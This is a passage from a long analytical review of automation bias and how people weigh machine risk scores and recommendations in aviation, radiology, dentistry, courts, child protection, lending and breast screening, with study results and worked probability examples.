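Too much trust in the machine can't fully explain why radiologists made more errors when they saw CheXpert's middling scores, though it is the usual explanation when people do worse with a machine's help. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the same radiologists gave the scores too little weight on average.

### Planted errors in the cockpit

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces it to a study of pilots in simulated flights by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions.

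*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight short flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events across the flights. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. It was right on 88 events, silent on six and wrong on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

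Researchers distinguish two kinds of error in such tests. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and a commission error is following a wrong instruction despite better evidence. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

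Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got fewer right on the 12 events where the aid failed, but more than made up for this on the other 88. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Aviation Today (2000) nevertheless wrote that the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

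### Why following wrong advice isn't proof of bias

Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no cases and an aid is right on 90%. Their mistakes are unrelated and nothing indicates which answers are doubtful, so her best policy is to follow the aid every time. Over 1,000 cases, this corrects 270 of her mistakes and introduces 70 new ones. A researcher who looked only at the 100 cases with wrong advice would see her accuracy fall from 70% to zero, although she had followed the best policy.

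Someone who gives the aid too little weight can also make an error by following it. Say she thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer is "yes", and the aid's answer is "yes", with evidence that should multiply her odds by 9. The correct estimate is 86%. If she gives the evidence half the correct weight, multiplying her odds by 3 instead, she reaches 67% and still answers "yes". If this is one of the rare cases where the aid is wrong, her error counts as automation bias under the test.

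Planting errors in an aid's advice shows how much damage a bad recommendation can cause. To show that people overweight advice in general, a study also needs to measure how much they gain from good advice and compare their responses with what the aid's actual reliability would justify.

### When the computer misses a cancer

Some of the strongest evidence of harm on difficult cases comes from mammography, where computer-aided detection tools mark areas that might be cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested a tool that showed marks but no probabilities. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, 20 of which the tool had failed to mark correctly. Twenty readers saw the tool's marks and 19 others didn't. The table shows how often each group correctly decided whether to recall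 the patient for further tests.

| Case | With the marks | Without the marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Overall, readers with the marks recalled 52% of the cancers, while those without them recalled 68%. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, but even without those six, readers with the marks recalled fewer, at 61% compared with 73%.

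The readers with the marks recalled fewer patients in every row, even when the marks were correct, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers. The researchers couldn't assign readers to groups at random because they decided to recruit the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. If such differences account for the entire 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers, roughly 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers would still be attributable to the tool.

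The first group may have had good reason to find a missing mark reassuring. They had all used the tool in an earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. The researchers deliberately hid this change, and Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on missing marks can be rational.

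In their 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues suggest a mechanism that applies particularly to borderline cases. A reader working alone might recall a patient with a moderately suspicious shadow, to be safe. With the tool available, she waits to see whether it marks the shadow, and sends the patient home if it doesn't. She may have looked just as carefully, but she now needs stronger evidence to recall a patient without a mark. Readers may also search less thoroughly, or run short of time from checking so many false marks.

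*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the marks. The trial had found no significant average effect. The researchers sorted the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them without help, and the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases.

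For the 44 less discriminating readers, the marks raised the share of the 45 easier cancers they recalled by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six best readers, the marks lowered the share of the 15 hardest cancers they recalled by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7).

The second result comes from only about 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing where the effects were largest. The six readers may also have been partly lucky when they read without the marks. If so, they would have done worse on another reading even without the marks. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck had little influence, but with so few readers it's hard to rule out.

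### Wrong suggestions and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, this served to make the system credible. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong.

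| Radiologists' experience | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging pointed out. The inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms overall. They might have scored higher or lower without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the suggestions, including the planted errors, helped or harmed them on average.

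Dratsch proposed showing each output's probability as a possible safeguard, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. CheXpert's users saw probabilities and still did worse when the probabilities were in the middle of the range.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the 2026 study of 20 radiology residents, also included deliberately wrong estimates, which differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. On malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

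On the intermediate cases, where the findings themselves were ambiguous, accuracy fell from 64% with a correct middling estimate to 40% with one that was wrongly high or low. That drop was not statistically significant, with only 25 answers in each condition. The study also cannot show whether a correct middling estimate helps or harms accuracy compared with no estimate, because it had no group without one.

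### What happens with real tools

Studies of working tools avoid some of these problems, because the tool makes its own mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program that marks possible tooth decay on X-rays. Six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists judged 369 tooth surfaces without the program, then again with its marks at least four weeks later. Three other radiologists had agreed on the correct stage of decay for each surface.

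The program rarely raised false alarms, but it found only 55% of the decayed surfaces. The table shows how its marks changed what people found.

| Group | Decayed surfaces found, without and with marks | Sound surfaces recognised, without and with marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 59%, 60% | 95%, 97% |
| General dentists | 72%, 64% | 92%, 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 78%, 70% | 91%, 94% |

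The dentists and radiologists shifted towards the program's pattern, missing more decay and raising fewer false alarms. When Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues scored how close each answer was to the correct stage, the students improved significantly. The radiologists' score fell, but not significantly, and the study was too small to detect modest changes. All three groups felt more confident with the marks, even when they were wrong.

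AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a similar shift in a 2026 pilot led by Yan Chen. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on 14 normal cases that it wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, whereas following the tool would have lowered it.

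One of those normal cases shows how fairly low scores can reassure people. Six of the 10 readers wanted to recall the patient when they worked alone, but only two wanted to when the tool showed them suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. CheXpert's middling scores instead raised radiologists' estimates. A single mammogram is weak evidence, but the direction of the effect may depend on whether the score is higher or lower than the reader expected.

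Readers in both studies always worked without the tool first, so practice and second thoughts could explain part of the changes. The same is true of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), which found a much smaller response to AI advice. Ten residents made 2,230 assessments of mammograms and later reconsidered them with a tool's output. They changed the category in only 9.7% of cases and their confidence in 19.2%. They could see their original answers, which may have made them more reluctant to switch than Dratsch's radiologists, who had not given earlier answers.

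### Too little weight and too much

Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the evidence in the score more weight than one's own evidence. By that definition, the radiologists they studied showed the opposite, automation neglect.

But the right weight for a score varies from case to case. In the earlier worked example, a radiologist put a patient at 25%, and a score of 40% that added no new information still moved her to 38%, past her 30% threshold. Suppose she puts a second patient at 25% and sees the same score, but this score is based entirely on information she hasn't already used. She should move to 67%, but with the same weights she again ends at 38%.

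So she moves 13 points for each patient, when she should move 0 for one and 42 for the other. On average she gives the score too little weight, but she still orders a follow-up for the first patient that she should have skipped. Whether this is automation bias depends on the definition. If it means giving a machine more weight than it deserves, as it ordinarily does, she is biased about the first patient. In Agarwal and colleagues' sense, she neglects the score and also counts the same evidence twice.

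Telling her to trust the model less would help with the first patient but make her estimate for the second even worse. She would do better to ask how much of the score she could have predicted from what she had already seen.

### Do people lean on the machine when they are unsure?

A larger change of mind on borderline cases doesn't necessarily mean that people rely on the machine more. Evidence that doubles the odds takes someone from 50% to 67%, but takes someone at 5% only to about 10%, even if both give it the same weight. It still seems plausible that people rely on a machine most when they can't decide, which would make borderline cases especially risky.

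Direct evidence is mixed. In the earlier mammography trial, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers who had hesitated over a normal case tended to move towards the correct decision when they saw the marks, but found no such pattern for cancers. In the 2026 resident study, the estimated odds of adopting a wrong risk estimate were about twice as high for intermediate cases as for malignant ones, but the confidence interval ran from 0.81 to 5.04, so there may be no difference. Kovach and colleagues' participants changed their estimates most when they were nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, which is the opposite of what this idea predicts.

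Relying on an automated aid when unsure is often the right choice. If someone is right on 55% of hard cases and 95% of easy ones, and an aid is right on 80% of each, they should follow the aid only on the hard cases. Relying on the aid becomes a problem when it is also less accurate on the cases people find hard, as it was in Povyakalo and colleagues' data. The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hardest. The less discriminating readers, working alone, recalled 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the hardest.

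A confidence score could in principle fix this by warning people when the tool's confidence is low. A missing mark gives no such warning, because it looks the same whether the tool found nothing suspicious or came just short of marking something. The mammography and dental results are therefore weaker evidence about scores than about recommendations shown without them.

### Who is harmed?

Experience protected people from planted errors in both Dratsch's study and the resident study. But Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor subspecialty nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how CheXpert's scores affected radiologists, and that weaker radiologists didn't consistently benefit more.

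These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. In a test with planted errors, people score better if they resist bad advice. CheXpert's scores were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading, so an experienced radiologist who resisted all of them would avoid some harm and miss some benefit. Experienced people can also lose more accuracy by following an aid that is worse than they are. That could be why the best mammography readers appeared to do worse on the hardest cancers, and why the dental radiologists found less decay when they used a program that missed nearly half of the decay present.

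Martin, who reanalysed the radiology experiment, did find that radiologists' knowledge of their own accuracy predicted how the scores affected them. This makes sense, because a radiologist deciding when to defer to the model has to judge her own reliability as well as the model's. Years of practice may not teach her how reliable she is if she rarely finds out which of her readings were wrong.

### What the rules say

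Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act became law in August 2024, but this requirement doesn't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes programs that analyse medical images, such as CheXpert. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in its 2022 guidance on the exemption that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when decisions are urgent. The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026, but the review condition still applies because it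 is in the statute.

Warning radiologists about over-reliance would not by itself correct the mistake that Agarwal and colleagues describe. A radiologist who already gives the score too little weight might discount the score further, even when it reflects something she has missed. Letting her review the basis for the score could help more, if it shows her which parts of the evidence she has already counted.

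## What happens in courts, child protection, lending and breast screening?

Judges, child-protection workers, loan officers and radiologists use model scores in real decisions. Researchers have measured how much the scores change those decisions, but they can seldom tell whether borderline cases turned out better or worse. Many tools also show a category or a recommendation instead of a probability, so the evidence on confidence scores is mostly indirect.

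### What a jump at a cut-off shows

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. If the score is below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommend diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison. Judges can ignore the recommendation. Someone just below the cut-off is about as likely to reoffend as someone just above it, but only the first gets the recommendation. If judges treat the two very differently, the recommendation is probably the reason.

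This comparison is called a regression discontinuity design. Researchers plot decisions against the score, fit a line on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The method assumes nothing else changes abruptly at that point. It would fail if, for example, officials lowered the scores of defendants they favoured to get them below the cut-off.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that people just below Virginia's risk-score cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

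A jump like this shows that the recommendation influenced judges, but not that it made them less accurate. Suppose judges lock up 40% of people just below a cut-off and 46% of those just above it. Without the score, they might have locked up 43% of both groups, or 46% of both. The jump would be the same in either case, and it doesn't measure whether judges locked up the right people.

The cut-off may also be far from a judge's own decision threshold. Virginia introduced its score to divert a large share of low-risk offenders, and a judge who weighs the two kinds of error differently might find many cases near the cut-off easy to decide. These cases are borderline only by the model's score.

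### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky could see a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss court, but they received no recommendation based on it. A new policy then recommended that they not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

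Other things also changed at the line between moderate and high risk, so Albright measured the jump there before and after June 2011 and took the difference. Decisions not to require money bail rose by around 40% for cases just under the line. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

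The recommendation also affected cases where judges could have learned almost nothing from it. Among people accused only of misdemeanors who had none of the tool's risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges by shifting some of the blame to whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime.

This mechanism differs from the double-counting in the radiology experiment. A judge can estimate the risk correctly, with or without the recommendation, and still change her decision because one kind of mistake would now harm her less. A probability alone might protect her less, since she would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

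### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether judges became more accurate, researchers need to know what defendants would have done if released. They can observe this only for the defendants judges released, a limitation known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them reoffend before trial. She was right about the other 48. Her accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 40 she detained would have reoffended, to 88%, if all of them would have.

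A randomised trial can still show whether a score changed her accuracy. Suppose that when she sees the score for another 100 similar defendants, she releases 50, of whom 8 reoffend:

| | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released and didn't reoffend | 48 | 42 |
| Released and reoffended | 12 | 8 |
| First row minus second row | 36 | 34 |

Her accuracy is the number in the last row plus the number of defendants, out of 100, who would reoffend if released. Nobody knows the second number, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups on average. Her accuracy has therefore fallen by 2 percentage points, even though fewer of the people she released reoffended. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through her decisions.

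If the court calculated scores for both groups and randomly chose which ones to show, researchers could do the same calculation separately for each range of scores and directly test for harm in borderline cases. At a cut-off, they can use the calculation to compare one label with the other, but not with having no score.

Risk scores can also affect the outcomes that researchers later use to check them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites work by Bo Cowgill on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. Cowgill found that judges sometimes use its scores in bail decisions and that those decisions affect whether defendants reoffend. If a "high risk" label leads to a harsher decision that makes someone more likely to reoffend, the label will look more accurate than it was.

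Comparing judges with the algorithm itself is harder, because the algorithm would have released some people the judges detained. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) developed methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions. Differences between judges help when courts assign cases more or less at random, because a lenient judge releases some of the people a strict one would have detained, and researchers can then see how those people behave.

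Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These results don't show that the recommendations harmed anyone's judgement, because a judge can do worse than the algorithm and still benefit from it. For example, a judge might be right 60% of the time alone and 65% of the time with an algorithm that is right 68% of the time.

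### Courts with and without a score

Travis County, Texas, began using a risk score on January 14, 2013, without announcing the date in advance. It had scored nobody before then, and from that day it scored over 75% of the people booked. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked just before and just after the change. This is also a regression discontinuity design, but its cut-off is a date, so it compares having a score with not having one.

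Pretrial detention fell by 7–10%, and the researchers could rule out a meaningful rise in violent reoffending before trial. They found weaker evidence of a small rise in nonviolent reoffending. Some increase would be likely just because more people were free to commit crimes, so it doesn't show that judges made worse decisions. The results also combine defendants at all levels of risk, and officers often added a recommendation to the score.

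Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the risk score with those who weren't, before and after Virginia introduced it. Among nonviolent offenders, the score shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores, without changing the total. This should have reduced reoffending if judges had been targeting the wrong people before, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

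This is partly because judges had goals besides preventing crime. They were lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts traditionally consider less blameworthy. Using the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Following every recommendation would have raised it by 15 points. Counting every departure from the score as an error would ignore the judges' other goals.

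The score may also have provided little useful information. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's own prediction model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could still separate higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones.

Harvard Law School's A2J Lab ran a randomised trial of another pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, with judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score adds up points for nine risk factors. Giving it to judges made little overall difference to their decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There was tentative evidence that it prevented unnecessarily harsh decisions about women. As with the radiologists, an average effect near zero doesn't rule out harm in borderline cases.

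### Child protection

When someone reports suspected child abuse to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the worker who decides whether to investigate sees a model's risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied these decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), using a technical fault that had made the system show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

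The workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, which could alert them to a score that didn't fit. A worker may get no such warning about a calibrated mid-range score, because it can fit the records and still lead the worker to count the same facts twice.

In a randomised trial of a similar tool, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) found that access to it reduced the number of children who later went to hospital with injuries. Hospital records make selective labels less of a problem, because an injured child can appear in them whether or not anyone investigated the family. The average reduction is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that workers made better decisions about reports with middling scores.

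### Loan officers who can overrule the model

A Chinese company that lends to small businesses used a model to make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses, and the model rejected too many applications. The company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. The officers see the model's recommendation and suggested terms, then usually spend about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant.

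*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model. On average, the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money borrowed. The officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, and the median difference was close to zero. But the middle half of the differences spanned more than 6 percentage points, so the small average combines large gains on some loans with large losses on others.

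The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the approved loans. The company had brought in the officers because the model rejected so many people, so this figure doesn't necessarily show that they distrusted it. Officers tended to add more value when they recorded information that is hard to put into a model, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower or were processing applications at the busiest times.

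Loan officers' judgement also added less when cases were complex, for example because they had little experience of the borrower's industry. This is a reason to doubt that human judgement is always most valuable in difficult cases, although a complex case is not the same as one with an uncertain score. These findings are correlations, and officers may have faced different kinds of borrowers in each situation.

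The data exclude applicants the officers rejected. The study therefore underestimates the officers' value if they were good at spotting bad loans the model would have approved, and overestimates it if they mostly turned away good borrowers. Every officer also saw the model's recommendation, so the study can't show how they would have done without it.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an already accurate model. Some could see the main factors behind its recommendation. They didn't disagree with the model much more often than those who couldn't, but their disagreements were better targeted. They were more likely to improve a decision when the model's reasons appeared to contradict each other. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

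Lu says collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans. The experiment varied access to the model's reasons, not to its confidence, though it is sometimes summarised as evidence for pushing back against AI. The experiment suggests people need a way to tell which recommendations to challenge. A confidence score could provide that if it were low when the model was wrong, but it wouldn't show what evidence the model had used.

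### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people can make good decisions while seeing a score comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned the women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with Transpara, a commercial AI system.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and required 44% fewer readings. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then counted the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and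 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

The radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 for every mammogram, both in their worklist and next to the image. The score ranked mammograms by how suspicious they were and did not give the probability of cancer. The developers had set the scale so that each score would go to about a tenth of mammograms, so a 9 meant that a mammogram was more suspicious than about 80% of others.

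For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious areas and give each one a separate score of up to 98. The radiologists first read the image without these marks. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system flagged the top 1% as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

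*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, gives results by score. The middle row below comes from subtracting the extra-high-risk group from all mammograms scored 10.

| AI risk score | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
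| 1 to 9 | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 | 8% |
| 10, but not extra high risk | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| Extra high risk | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

The radiologists didn't just follow the system, since they recalled fewer than 40% of the women it rated as highest risk. The middle row may be the closest to a borderline group. The radiologists found cancer in 3% of these women, compared with 0.6% of all women screened with AI. They recalled one in ten of them, and 32% of those recalled had cancer, so their judgment added a lot of information beyond the score.

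But the table can't show whether seeing the score helped them. Without it, they might have recalled 60 women with cancer in the middle row, or 80. The researchers never ran the AI on the standard group's mammograms, so they can't compare women with similar scores across the two groups. The trial also tested the score together with the marks, the recall instructions and the change from two readers to one for most women, so its good result applies to the combination.

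Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected a low-risk score to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms, and a high-risk score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They conclude there was no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate didn't rise. That is weak evidence, since using one radiologist instead of two tends to reduce false alarms anyway, and the rate could have risen at some scores and fallen at others without changing overall.

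The trial's data could still provide a better test. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms for analysis with newer software. If researchers scored the standard group's mammograms with the original software, they could compare the two groups' recalls and cancers at the same score. The comparison would be cleanest for scores of 10, because two radiologists read those mammograms in both groups. It would still include the effects of the marks and the recall instructions.

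### How professionals differ from experimental participants

Radiologists behave differently in experiments even when they read the same images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares decisions about 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, in real screening and in an experiment:

| Setting | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
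| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

Participants in the experiment were much more ready to suspect cancer than usual, probably because it was so common in the set. The AI's developers had calibrated it to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, and using it moved participants part of the way back towards their usual standard. They missed 23 more cancers but raised 71 fewer false alarms. Their decisions improved only if a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. Screening programmes would probably say a miss is worse than that, but they also see far fewer cancers, so the balance of errors would be different in practice.

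Experimental participants also don't have to defend their decisions in public. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who wouldn't have. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large US courts said they cited risk scores selectively, and some used them to justify punitive decisions. If a judge cites a score only when it supports what she already wanted to do, it may appear in her stated reasons without having changed her decision.

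People's responses to a tool can also change over months or years. Virginia's judges appeared to use the risk score less over time, while the hospital radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study came to reject fewer of their model's positive findings. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more as they saw the test results of recalled women, though the increase could also be due to chance.

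That feedback is incomplete in the same way as the researchers' data. Radiologists soon find out whether a woman they recalled had cancer, but they may wait years to learn about a cancer they missed. Judges don't find out what a detained defendant would have done if released, and lenders rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The fact-checkers, by contrast, saw the correct answer after every statement.

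## Is it better to hide, simplify or keep the score for borderline cases?

The best choice for borderline cases depends largely on whether people have information that the model lacks. Courts and hospitals often simplify the model's output. Virginia's judges saw a recommendation, and the Swedish radiologists saw a rank from 1 to 10. A designer could also hide the score when the model's confidence is low, or assign each case to either the model or a person so that nobody has to combine the model's output with their own judgment.

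### A label instead of a number

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested simplifying the score with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender, for a total of 7,450 decisions. The applications listed the loan size, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. Specialists earned 10 cents for approving someone who had repaid on time or rejecting someone who hadn't. Both errors cost them the same, so the threshold for approval was a 50% chance of repayment on time.

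The model estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Every specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order:

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the model's score | 69.8% |
| Application and "above or below 50" | 73.8% |
| Application and "above or below 30" | 68.8% |
| Application and "above or below 70" | 66.6% |

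Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, so the specialists added little on their own. Their accuracy was 2 points higher when they saw the exact score, which could be chance. With the label that had a cut-off of 50, they were 4 points more accurate than with the exact score, and they also decided about three seconds faster.

The 4-point advantage is statistically significant but not very robust. Adjusting for which applications each specialist saw shrinks it to 2.9 points. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage is 1.8 points, which is no longer significant.

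Removing information could help, though this may seem odd. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all applicants repay. Of those who score above 50%, half score 55% and half score 95%, for an average of 75%. A specialist reads an application and estimates a 35% chance of repayment. The model has already used everything in the application, so her estimate adds nothing, and she should approve anyone who scores above 50%.

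But she treats the score as independent evidence, so a score of 55% raises her estimate only to 40%, and she rejects the applicant. If the display instead groups the 55% and 95% scores under the label "above 50", she treats both as 75%, raises her estimate to 62% and approves. She would have approved the 95% applicants anyway, so the label changes only her decisions about the 55% group, where she is now right 55% of the time instead of 45%.

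Now suppose her 35% reflects information the model didn't have, such as a call to the applicant's employer. Combining her estimate with a score of 55% correctly gives 40%, so she should reject. The label, which helped her when she knew nothing extra, now leads her to approve because it hides how weak the model's evidence is. She is right 40% of the time instead of 60%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their experiment around the first situation. The model had all the information in the application, and the researchers told the specialists so. They also confirmed that adding the specialists' own estimates to the model's score didn't help predict who would repay.

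### Where to put the cut-off

The results for 30 and 70 show that a label can easily be useless. Someone who follows a cut-off of 70 will reject applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, and someone who follows one of 30 will approve applicants with a 40% chance. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best cut-off is close to the decision threshold, the point where a person who had only the score would change her decision. The bonus had set this threshold at 50%.

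Outside an experiment, people have different thresholds for acting on a score. A label with a cut-off at the median radiologist's threshold would push those most averse to false alarms towards follow-ups that they consider unjustified. With an exact score, each radiologist can apply her own values instead of the label designer's.

Even the loan specialists didn't agree on a cut-off. When asked to choose one, many chose a number above 50, although 50 was the best choice under the bonus scheme. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest this reflects the specialists' training, which emphasises picking out clearly good applicants. The researchers also used each specialist's past decisions to predict which cut-off would suit them. They estimate that about 45% of specialists would do better with a cut-off other than 50, and that personal cut-offs would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points. They haven't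 yet reported a test of this.

### Did the label help at middling scores?

An appendix to the loan study sorts the decisions by the model's score and by the specialist's own first estimate. It is one of the few direct comparisons of a number, a label and no model on borderline cases.

| | Application only | With the score | With "above or below 50" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Model's score** | | | |
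| 0 to 33 | 80.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% |
| 34 to 66 | 60.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
| 67 to 100 | 70.1% | 75.1% | 77.8% |
| **Specialist's own estimate** | | | |
| 0 to 33 | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.3% |
| 34 to 66 | 64.9% | 66.2% | 72.8% |
| 67 to 100 | 75.9% | 77.9% | 82.8% |

The pattern resembles the radiology results. The exact score helped when the model was fairly sure, but specialists who saw a middling score did 3 points worse than those who saw no score. When the specialist was the one who was unsure, the score did no harm. Specialists did better with the label than with the exact score in both kinds of borderline case, by 8 points when the model was unsure and by 7 when the specialist was.

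Judging from the percentages, each figure for middling scores is based on 430 to 550 decisions. Chance could easily produce a 3-point loss in samples of that size, so the loss is only weak evidence that showing the number did harm. Chance is much less likely to explain the 8-point gap between the number and the label.

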